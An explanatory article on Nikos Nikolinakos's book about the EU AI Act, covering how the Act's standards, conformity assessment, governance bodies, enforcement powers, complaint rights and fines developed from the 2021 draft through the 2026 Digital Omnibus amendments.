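# Nikos Th. Nikolinakos on governance, enforcement and standards under the EU AI Act

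## Who is Nikos Nikolinakos, and what does his book on the AI Act cover?

Nikos Th. Nikolinakos is a technology lawyer in Athens who wrote a 741-page book on the European Union's AI Act. Springer published it in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It bans a short list of practices, attaches conditions to a longer list of uses and leaves most AI alone. A large share of its text sets out who writes the technical standards, who checks a system before it goes on sale, and which authority can order it off the market later. Nikolinakos spent about ninety pages on these arrangements. The EU has since been so slow to put them in place that in July 2026 it postponed the Act's central obligations.

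### The lawyer and his books

According to *Nikos Th Nikolinakos*, a profile in the law firm directory Legal 500, he is managing partner of Nikolinakos & Partners, where he co-heads the technology, media and telecoms practice and leads the competition practice. Before founding the firm, he was general counsel of a major telecoms operator. He has also been a senior in-house adviser on competition law and regulatory policy at EETT, the Greek telecoms and post regulator. He now advises companies, and Legal 500 lists Twitter, Meta and Netflix among the firm's key clients. This background is relevant because he weighs companies' comments on a draft law against those of consumer groups, though it is not evidence of a slant.

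In *EU Policy and Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Related Technologies*, Nikolinakos (2023) wants a legal framework that promotes innovation and investment while addressing the risks of certain uses of AI. This moderate aim is close to the EU's own stated aim for the Act, and it emphasizes uses of the technology rather than the technology itself.

Nikolinakos starts from the draft AI Act that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in April 2021. He compares it with the successive "compromise" texts of the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, up to the version adopted in December 2022. He then goes through the amendments that committees and political groups tabled in the European Parliament, and the comments of companies, business and consumer associations, and civil society groups. The approach suits EU law, whose odder phrases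 often make sense only when readers know who wanted what. It also becomes outdated quickly, because the final agreement can supersede any of the drafts.

A second book by Nikolinakos, *Adapting the EU civil liability regime to the digital age* (2024, 637 pages), covers who pays when an AI system causes harm, and how a victim can prove fault or causation when nobody can see why the system did what it did. Here too he compares the Commission's proposals with the positions of the Council and Parliament.

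Springer sells the chapters of the 2023 book, but the front matter, table of contents and publisher's description are free to read, as are a few shorter texts such as the guide to Greek technology law by Nikolinakos, Kouvelou and Spyropoulos (2025), *TMT 2025*. These sources are good evidence of which questions he took up, in what order and at what length, but they don't show what he concluded, such as whether he thought the fines too low or the outside inspectors too few. On such points, we can go only by the drafts and the adopted law.

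### Where the book deals with applying the Act

The first three of the book's four parts trace how the EU arrived at a draft law, from a 2017 Parliament resolution on robotics through an expert group's ethics guidelines. Two documents from 2020 matter most for enforcement, and Nikolinakos gives each a chapter.

One is the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence, a consultation document in which the Commission proposed an "ecosystem of excellence" (investment and research) and an "ecosystem of trust" (regulation). Nikolinakos spends about 36 pages on the possible scope of the regulation alone. The other is a Parliament resolution of the same year, which included a draft regulation on ethical principles. Parliament wanted supervisory authorities, a compliance assessment for high-risk technologies and a "European certificate of ethical compliance". The Commission's 2021 draft kept the idea of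 a lead authority in each member state but replaced the ethics certificate with the CE mark, which toys and medical devices also carry.

The proposed AI Act itself fills chapter 8, which runs from page 327 to the end and takes up more than half the book. The parts on application sit in its second half:

| Subject | Pages | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and common specifications | 510–522 | Technical rules that a provider can follow to show compliance |
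| Governance | 604–640 | The European Artificial Intelligence Board, national authorities, and the bodies that check systems before sale |
| Market surveillance and enforcement | 640–664 | Checks on systems already in use, access to data, complaints |
| Penalties | 664–669 | Fines and other sanctions |
| Measures in support of innovation | 669–682 | Regulatory sandboxes (supervised testing schemes), real-world tests, help for small firms |

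Page counts give a rough idea of what was being debated in 2022. The book spends 27 pages on live facial recognition and similar biometric identification by police, more than on all of market surveillance and about five times as many as on penalties. Within governance, the longest part (16 pages) covers conformity assessment and the bodies that carry it out. Two headings, on lodging complaints directly with authorities and on testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, end in question marks. Both issues were open because the Commission's draft had provided for neither.

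The book's coverage now looks thinnest on general-purpose AI, which gets four pages. These are models that can serve many different purposes, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The adopted Act devotes a whole chapter to them, and the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises them.

### The basic ideas of the Act

The Act sorts AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official explainer, distinguishes four levels:

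- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices outright. Examples are social scoring, emotion recognition at work or in schools, and the untargeted scraping of online images to build facial recognition databases.
- **High risk.** A company may sell these systems only if they meet set requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Software that sorts job applications belongs here, as do credit scoring, exam marking and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery.
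- **Limited risk.** Here the main duty is openness, for instance marking synthetic images as synthetic.
- **Minimal or no risk.** The Act imposes no specific requirements on these systems, and most AI falls into this group.

A system can become high-risk in two ways, each with its own deadline. It can be a safety component of a product already covered by EU safety law, or be such a product itself, if the product requires an outside check. Or its purpose can be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, education and access to essential services. A provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document that assessment and register the system.

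Most duties under the Act fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system in a professional capacity. A software company that sells a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and a bank that uses the tool to shortlist applicants is a deployer. Nikolinakos's chapter headings use the 2021 draft's term for a deployer, "user". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's full current text, with this year's changes marked.

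For high-risk systems, the Act uses the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general model for product safety. Legislators set only the essential requirements, in broad terms, and European standards bodies supply the technical detail at the Commission's request. A product that follows the standards is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. The manufacturer carries out the prescribed check, alone or with an outside body, then declares conformity and affixes the CE mark. The product can then circulate in every member state. National authorities monitor the market and step in if a product proves dangerous.

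All of this had the advantage of already existing in 2021, with its own offices, procedures and habits, but it was developed for physical goods. Malik and Solaiman (2025), in *Appraising the Institutional Framework of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)*, argue that a law built on the product-safety model risks inheriting that model's limitations. They also find overlapping roles and unclear mandates among the institutions in charge. The worry about the model seems reasonable, because a laboratory can measure whether a lift brakes in time, but it is much harder to write a technical standard for whether a recruitment tool treats applicants fairly, which is partly a legal and moral question.

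### From the 2021 draft to the dates now in force

The Council agreed its version, known as the general approach, on 6 December 2022. At the end of February 2023, Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, were still circulating new wording on sandboxes and on the role of a dedicated AI enforcement office, according to IAPP's *Co-rapporteurs circulate latest AI Act compromises* (2023). Parliament settled its position in June. The hardcover of Nikolinakos's book went on sale on 7 July, but its analysis stops at the proposed amendments and the position Parliament was likely to take. It doesn't cover anything the institutions settled after that, including their final agreement.

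Parliament approved the negotiated Act on 13 March 2024 (Lin, 2024, *The Frontiers of Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). The Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. Legislators staggered companies' obligations over three years, with most of the high-risk rules due on 2 August 2026 and those for AI inside regulated products a year later.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the "Digital Omnibus on AI". The reasons given in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) are mostly failures of preparation. Member states were late in designating authorities and the bodies that check systems, and the harmonised standards for high-risk systems did not exist. The Commission expected savings of roughly €297 million to €433 million. It carried out no impact assessment because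 it considered the amendments technical. That description is generous, since postponing the high-risk rules matters to people such as job applicants facing a CV-sorting tool. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) singles out this postponement as the most consequential change.

The Commission wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support tools. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which at least lets companies plan. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, by 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) was the result. It appeared in the Official Journal on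 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

Guides from before July 2026 therefore give the wrong dates for high-risk systems. The current ones, from that regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, and the first eight bans |
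| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; deadline for member states to designate authorities and adopt penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency; enforcement begins for the rules already applicable |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
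| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox in operation in each member state |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under EU safety law |

As of December 2026, all nine bans apply, but the requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply because they were delayed by sixteen months for the listed uses and twelve months for products.

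Each month of postponement also allows more designs to avoid the high-risk requirements, which apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Under the amending regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit of a given type and model before the deadline may go on selling identical units without additional certification. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, since their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design has changed.

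## How does a high-risk system show that it complies before it is sold?

For most of the uses listed in Annex III, a provider checks its own system, declares that it complies and affixes the CE mark. Outside inspectors check some biometric systems and also AI in products that already need an inspection, such as many medical devices.

### From legal requirement to CE mark

The legal requirements are deliberately broad. Training data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, and a system's accuracy must be "appropriate". Nobody can test whether accuracy is "appropriate" without first defining how to measure it, and under the New Legislative Framework the standards bodies do this.

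The Commission starts the process by formally requesting standards. For AI, it sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Experts on their joint AI committee, JTC 21, set up in June 2021, draft a text by consensus, and CEN and CENELEC publish it. The published text has no special legal force at first. The Commission then reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's law gazette. Only a cited standard creates the presumption of conformity, as *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains.

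An authority can still rebut the presumption of conformity by showing that a system falls short. The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so following a standard on risk management does not show that a system is accurate enough. Standards are voluntary, and a provider may use its own methods if it explains why they are good enough. Few will want to, because the extra cost and administrative burden usually push companies towards the standard, as Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*.

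The next step is the conformity assessment. In its simplest form, internal control, the provider first verifies that its quality management system (its written procedures for design, testing, data handling and so on) satisfies the Act. It then uses the technical documentation to check whether the system meets each requirement, and confirms that the development process matches the documentation. If these checks succeed, the provider signs the EU declaration of conformity, keeps the paperwork for ten years and affixes the CE mark, in digital form if the product is purely digital. Most Annex III systems are also registered in an EU database.

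A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system goes on learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications. Without that exception, such a system might need a new assessment every time it learned something.

### If there is no standard

If the standards bodies don't produce the standards, the Commission can write the technical rules itself. These common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, and a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

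The drafts that Nikolinakos compares differ on how freely the Commission may do this. The 2021 draft left it largely to the Commission's judgement. The Commission could act where no standard existed, where it found the standards insufficient, or where it saw a specific safety or fundamental rights concern. The Council's general approach made common specifications a fallback. The Commission had to request a standard first, and could adopt common specifications only if the standards bodies refused, missed the deadline or delivered a standard that didn't match the request.

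The adopted Act keeps the Council's sequence and adds another ground, that the standards insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns. However, the Commission may use any of these grounds only if the Official Journal cites no standard on the same requirements and no citation is likely within a reasonable period. This limits the fundamental rights ground, because once the Commission has cited a weak standard, it would have to withdraw the citation before it could write better common specifications.

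The standards bodies have missed their deadlines. In February 2026, the European Commission still told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans for common specifications. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gap, and would reconsider its position on common specifications if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Guidance is quicker to produce but carries no presumption of conformity.

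Nikolinakos briefly discusses two narrower presumptions, one of which concerns data. If a provider has trained and tested a system on data that reflect the geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting of its intended use, the law presumes that the data suit that setting. This is nearly circular and establishes little. A CV-sorting tool trained on Greek applications for use in Greece would benefit from the presumption but could still score women lower if Greek employers had done so in the past.

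The presumption for cybersecurity is more useful. A certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme counts as proof that a system meets the Act's cybersecurity requirement, to the extent that the certificate covers it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), which amends the Act, states that a system also satisfies this requirement if it meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and legislators repeated it to make it easier to find.

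### A recruitment tool and a facial recognition system

The Act prescribes internal control for every Annex III use except biometrics. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, assesses its own compliance whether or not it follows harmonised standards. Without standards, it must decide for itself what makes a set of past applications "sufficiently representative", which biases to test for and how large a gap between groups it can accept. It then records its answers, signs off and sells the software without a notified body seeing the file.

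The recitals justify this by citing the limited experience of professional certifiers outside product safety, and call it suitable for an initial phase. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses through a delegated act, without a new law. Berendt and colleagues want mandatory independent audits, arguing that self-certification in fields such as employment and education conflicts with basic principles of independent oversight. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that might sell such audits. The argument is still sound, because a company that has already spent its development budget is a poor judge of whether its product should be delayed.

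Software that searches recorded camera footage for a particular face is a form of remote biometric identification, and the type of assessment it needs depends on standards. If the company has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. If the standards don't exist, or the company has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, a notified body must assess the restricted part.

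The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It has access to the training, validation and testing data, can demand more evidence and can run its own tests. Its certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system, with periodic audits during that time. For software intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

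Providers of police systems can also choose internal control. Once a full set of standards is in place, a company that has followed them throughout could put facial recognition software for police on the market based on its own assessment. The content of the standards therefore matters much more for biometrics than for recruitment, where providers assess themselves whether or not they follow the standards.

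### Who inspects the inspectors

A notified body starts as an ordinary testing or certification organisation. It applies to the notifying authority of its member state with a description of what it can assess and, if it has one, an accreditation certificate. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They then have two weeks to object if the application included an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relied on other documentary evidence.

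The Digital Omnibus added a list of codes to define what each body may assess. For example, an organisation that wants to assess facial recognition would apply for two codes, one for remote biometric identification and one for machine learning on images and video. The list also has a code for emerging technologies, including AI agents.

A notified body must be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. The 2021 draft already contained these conditions. The adopted Act also bars the body and its staff from helping to design, market or use high-risk AI systems, and from consultancy that would compromise their judgement. The body needs permanent staff who understand AI and data, so it can't rely entirely on subcontractors for that expertise. The provider normally chooses the notified body and pays its fees, a weakness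 carried over from product safety regulation.

The notifying authority monitors the bodies it has designated and can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation. It may not sell assessments or consultancy. The Commission can investigate a body whose competence is in doubt. The 2021 draft then allowed it only to call on the member state to act, but the adopted Act lets it suspend or withdraw the designation itself if the member state does nothing.

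The drafts also differ on what a notified body may inspect. In the 2021 version, it could obtain the source code on a reasoned request if the assessment required it. The Council would have allowed this only after tests and documents had proved insufficient. The adopted Act keeps the Council's restriction but replaces source code with access to the training and trained models, including the relevant parameters. This suits machine learning better, because the code that runs a neural network reveals little about how the network will behave.

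Under the 2026 amendments, when a high-risk system supervised by the AI Office needs outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment. But the Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly.

### AI inside other products

For AI in products under EU safety law, the Act adds its requirements to the product's existing procedure. For example, the EU's Medical Devices Regulation already normally requires a notified body to examine software that looks for tumours in scans. The manufacturer follows that procedure, the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of it, and a single declaration of conformity covers both laws.

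The Digital Omnibus keeps this arrangement for medical devices and changes several of the details:

- The assessment now expressly includes the AI Act's quality management system, which the manufacturer may integrate into the one it already runs for medical devices.
- Notified bodies under product law can assess AI if an authority has already checked their independence and expertise. They must also apply for designation under the AI Act by 27 January 2028, about six months before the rules for such products take effect. A single application will do where the product law provides for one.
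- By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent or better protection, so that particular AI Act duties can be limited. The overall level of protection may not fall.
- If a system is both a regulated product and an Annex III use, the product's procedure applies.

Some product laws let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it has followed harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can still use that option, but only if it also follows standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which nobody could do today.

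Fewer products will count as high-risk. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A product that needs outside inspection only for reasons such as radio interference isn't high-risk either.

The biggest change is for machinery, which legislators moved to the part of Annex I where the AI Act mostly doesn't apply directly. The Commission must write corresponding AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those made for the AI Act. The amending regulation obliges the Commission to keep the level of protection consistent, but whether workers beside an AI-controlled robot keep the same protection depends on how it drafts the new requirements.

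### One standard so far

The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, with a deadline of April 2025. It replaced the request in June 2025. The standards bodies missed both the original deadline and the new one, which slides from the Council of the EU give as August 2026.

To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards asked for a small group of experts already involved to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to the organisations' *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They aimed to have the key standards by the fourth quarter of 2026. The drafts also had problems other than delay. When about a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025, the Commission found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards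 fitted together.

The first standard to arrive was EN 18286, on quality management systems, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The other standards were still in development as of 21 October, according to the European Parliament's research service.

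The Commission rejected the existing international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), for this purpose, although adopting it would have saved years. Its reason was that the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differ too much from the Act's. Management standards of this kind focus on risks to an organisation's objectives, while the Act is about risks to the people a system affects.

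EN 18286 concerns the provider's organisation and can't be used to judge whether a face-matching system is accurate enough. If the high-risk rules applied today, every provider of remote biometric identification would therefore still need a notified body.

The high-risk rules were postponed partly because the standards were late. Legally, the rules could have applied without standards, which are voluntary. In practice, each provider would have had to invent its own tests, and biometric providers would have had to use a notified body. The new dates will apply even if the standards are late again. There is some time to spare, since EN 18286 took three months from adoption to citation and the first high-risk rules are still about a year away.

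### Are standards bodies deciding questions of rights?

The main objection to this system is that private committees settle questions about discrimination and privacy, and large companies have the most time and money to spend on those committees. Berendt and colleagues quote the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who called standardisation "arguably where the real rulemaking in the AI Act will occur". Defenders of the system reply that legislators have already made the choices and that standards supply only the method.

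Much of that reply is right. Legislators decided which uses are high-risk, and they required providers to check for bias and to design systems that a person can oversee. A standard can't override these decisions, and an employer that discriminates still breaks equality law, whatever standard its software follows.

It works less well for measurements of fairness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A tool that shortlists exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors, but it picks 50% of the men and 30% of the women. To shortlist 40 of each, it would have to drop ten qualified men and add ten unqualified women. Which result is fairer depends on what one thinks equality requires, and on whether the test of "qualified" reflects past discrimination. The people who draft a standard decide this themselves if they prescribe one measure,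 and leave it to the provider if they let the provider choose a measure and record its reasons.

The Commission's review can't fully remove this problem. Under its checklist, a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements and also leave no room for arbitrary choices. It is hard to see how a standard for a fairness test could do both.

So it matters who sits on the committee, and this is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, says a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission cites a 2025 JTC 21 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence because the Commission holds no official statistics, the membership list omits professional affiliations, and an "independent" could be a consultant with corporate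 clients. The number of experts in each group also reveals little about who does the drafting.

The process is not purely corporate, however, because the EU also pays consumer, environmental and trade union organisations to take part in standardisation. The average annual grant is €1.37 million for the main consumer body, €833,000 for the main environmental body and €366,000 for the main trade union body, though these sums cover all subjects, not only AI. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group that produced EN 18286.

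Democratic control over standards comes mostly through the Commission. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and it can refuse to cite a standard. Berendt and colleagues object that neither Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. Both can file a formal objection after citation, but the Commission decides the outcome.

Secrecy about standards is harder to defend, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and in 2024 found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission argues that the ruling covers only cited standards, and that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court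 had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports no maladministration and describes the Commission's review of finished standards as meaningful. It also suggests that the Commission press the standards bodies for more openness, but the suggestions don't oblige CEN and CENELEC to publish anything. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they still can't find out which companies' experts wrote it.

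## Who enforces the Act, and what can they do?

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the AI Act. They can inspect a company's documents and data, order it to fix or withdraw a system, and fine it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026, it has also supervised many of the chatbots and platform features that the largest companies build. By June 2026, ten months after the deadline, only nine of the 27 member states had named both kinds of national authority that the Act requires.

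### The Board and the national authorities

In the 2021 draft, the European Artificial Intelligence Board consisted of the heads of the national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions. The Board was meant to advise the Commission, but the Commission chaired it, convened its meetings and prepared the agenda. The Board also needed the Commission's consent to adopt its rules of procedure.

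The Council's general approach gave each member state one representative on the European Artificial Intelligence Board and let one of them chair it, while the Commission attended without a vote. It also required standing subgroups for market surveillance authorities, notifying authorities and stakeholders. The adopted Act keeps most of this design. Under Recital 149, a government may send anyone from a public body who has the powers to coordinate nationally. Stakeholders now have a separate advisory forum, and a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts helps the AI Office and national authorities.

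The country holding the Council's rotating presidency has so far chaired the Board. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Board endorsed rules for an elected chair with a two-year term at its tenth meeting, on 18 November. But the Board still only advises and coordinates. Its counterpart under the GDPR can settle disputes between data protection authorities with binding decisions, whereas disputes between AI authorities go to the Commission.

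The 2021 draft would also have required each member state to have a single national supervisory authority, which would designate notified bodies and carry out market surveillance unless the state had organisational reasons to divide the work. The Council replaced this authority with at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. The adopted Act keeps this requirement and adds that a state with several market surveillance authorities must make one of them the single point of contact.

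States have used this freedom very differently. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. The Irish model puts people who already know a sector in charge of its AI, but somebody must decide who handles a system that fits several sectors or none.

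### The AI Office

The Commission set up the AI Office in January 2024, after Nikolinakos had finished his analysis. Parliament had wanted an independent EU body of that name with its own legal personality. The actual Office is part of the Commission's digital policy department and draws on its staff.

One of Nikolinakos's headings covers when the Commission can intervene in enforcement. In the 2021 draft, the Commission's main role was to decide whether a national measure was justified when member states disagreed. The adopted Act also made it the sole enforcer of the rules for general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

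The 2026 amendments extended the Office's exclusive powers to two groups of AI systems:

- systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model;
- systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

The first group has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and for certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

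ChatGPT falls into both groups, because OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. If a recruiter uses ChatGPT to rank applicants, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a national authority supervises the recruiter. If a start-up builds its own ranking tool on OpenAI's model, national authorities supervise the start-up.

The Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises, and some more specific ones set out in the amending regulation. It can request information informally or require it by a binding decision. A company may decline to answer an informal request, but may not mislead the Office. Officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with police help if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that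 the search is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether the investigation is necessary.

A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the Office may make binding instead of ruling on the infringement. Otherwise the Office must send the company its preliminary findings before it adopts a decision. It can then fine the company and impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. The Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase any of these penalties.

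The Commission is still writing some of the procedure. Under a draft of 12 October, any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Companies would see the case file only through outside advisers.

A national authority that suspects one of these companies can ask the Office to act. The Office must reply within four months, but it may refuse if it gives reasons, and the national authority can't take over the case.

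### One faulty system, step by step

Suppose that in 2028, when the high-risk rules for recruitment apply, a Finnish authority suspects that a CV-ranking tool sold across the EU scores women lower than equally qualified men. The provider assessed the tool itself, so no outside inspector has examined it.

The authority starts with the technical documentation and the training, validation and testing data. The provider must give it full access to these, remotely if necessary. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists source code as well, but an authority can demand it only after tests and documents have proved insufficient. The Council introduced the same restriction for notified bodies. Running matched CVs through a ranking tool will probably reveal more than its source code would.

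If the authority has sufficient reason to think that the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates the tool against all the Act's requirements. Because this case concerns discrimination, the authority must also inform and cooperate with the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. Under the 2026 amendments, those bodies get the provider's documents through the market surveillance authority. This spares companies duplicate requests, but it works poorly in a country without such an authority.

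If the tool fails the evaluation, the authority orders the provider to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The 2021 draft allowed a "reasonable period" for this, but the adopted Act sets a maximum of 15 working days. That is very little time to retrain and retest a model, so many providers would probably have to suspend sales first. The provider must correct the tool everywhere in the EU, not only in Finland.

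If the provider doesn't act, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the tool in Finland, and must notify the Commission and the other member states. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the law treats the measure as justified and every other state must take similar action. A single national authority can therefore, at least in theory, have a system removed from the whole EU market.

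An objection starts the EU safeguard procedure. The German authority might object, for example, that the Finnish test compared the wrong groups. The Commission then consults the Finnish authority and the provider, and decides within six months of the original notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. The 2021 draft allowed nine months. If the Commission upholds the ban, all member states must follow it; otherwise Finland must lift the ban. If the fault lies in a harmonised standard, the Commission must also have the standard reviewed.

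Three other situations have their own rules:

- **A system complies but is still dangerous.** A tool that ranks emergency calls might meet every requirement and still put callers with strong accents too far down the queue. The authority can order the provider to remove the risk, and the Commission reviews the measure. A certificate or a harmonised standard therefore does not protect a provider from intervention.
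- **The paperwork is wrong.** If the CE mark, the declaration of conformity, the registration or the technical documentation is missing, the authority can demand a correction without showing that anyone is at risk. If the provider does nothing, the authority can take the system off the market.
- **The provider has treated the system as not high-risk.** The authority can reassess this and impose the high-risk requirements. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid them.

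### Can people complain?

The 2021 draft did not include a right to complain, but the Council's general approach added one. Article 85 of the adopted Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. The complainant need not be a victim, so a trade union or a rival company can complain.

The authority has few duties towards a person who complains. It must take complaints into account in its market surveillance and handle them under its own procedures. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must investigate a complaint to the extent appropriate and tell the complainant about progress and the outcome. A complainant who hears nothing for three months can go to court. The GDPR also gives victims a right to compensation. Sacchetto and Carrer, in *Ensuring rights in the age of AI*,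 note that the AI Act leaves the details of complaint handling to each country, and recommend a standard procedure with an investigation phase and a right of appeal. Parliament had proposed a right to a judicial remedy against the supervisory authority, but the negotiators dropped it.

The difference arises because the Act is based on product-safety law, in which a complaint is a tip that helps inspectors decide what to check. That is adequate for a faulty kettle, which the buyer can return, but a rejected job applicant can't undo the rejection and may not know that software caused it. The Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that significantly affects them relies on a listed high-risk system. They must seek compensation under other laws, such as those on discrimination, data protection or product liability.

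Complaints about systems that only the AI Office supervises go to the Office, which has an online form. Complainants must identify themselves, name the country and describe the infringement in detail. According to the European Commission, the Office can pass a misdirected complaint to a national authority if the complainant agrees. The form does not cover breaches of the rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act, only companies that have built a model into their own systems have a right to complain about those breaches.

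### How large are the fines?

Each member state writes its own penalty rules within the Act's ceilings. For most companies, the ceiling is a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Infringement | 2021 draft | General approach (2022) | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €30m or 6% | €30m or 6% | €35m or 7% |
| Poor data in a high-risk system | €30m or 6% | €20m or 4% | €15m or 3% |
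| Most other duties | €20m or 4% | €20m or 4% | €15m or 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities | €10m or 2% | €10m or 2% | €7.5m or 1% |
| Small and medium-sized firms | Same ceilings | 3%, 2% or 1% | The lower of the two figures |

The Act is tougher than the draft on prohibited practices and much milder on the high-risk systems that most of its text concerns. For example, both versions prohibit AI toys designed to exploit young children's trust and push them into dangerous behaviour. A company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion that sells such a toy faces a maximum fine of €140 million under the Act, compared with €120 million under the draft. If the same company sells a recruitment tool that it trained on poor data, the maximum falls from €120 million under the draft to €60 million under the Act. Authorities must also weigh the gravity, duration and consequences of the infringement,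 so actual fines may be far below these maximums.

Under the draft, authorities could have fined a small firm with an annual turnover of €10 million up to €30 million for a prohibited practice, although they would have had to take its economic viability into account. The general approach would have limited the fine to €300,000, and the adopted Act limits it to €700,000.

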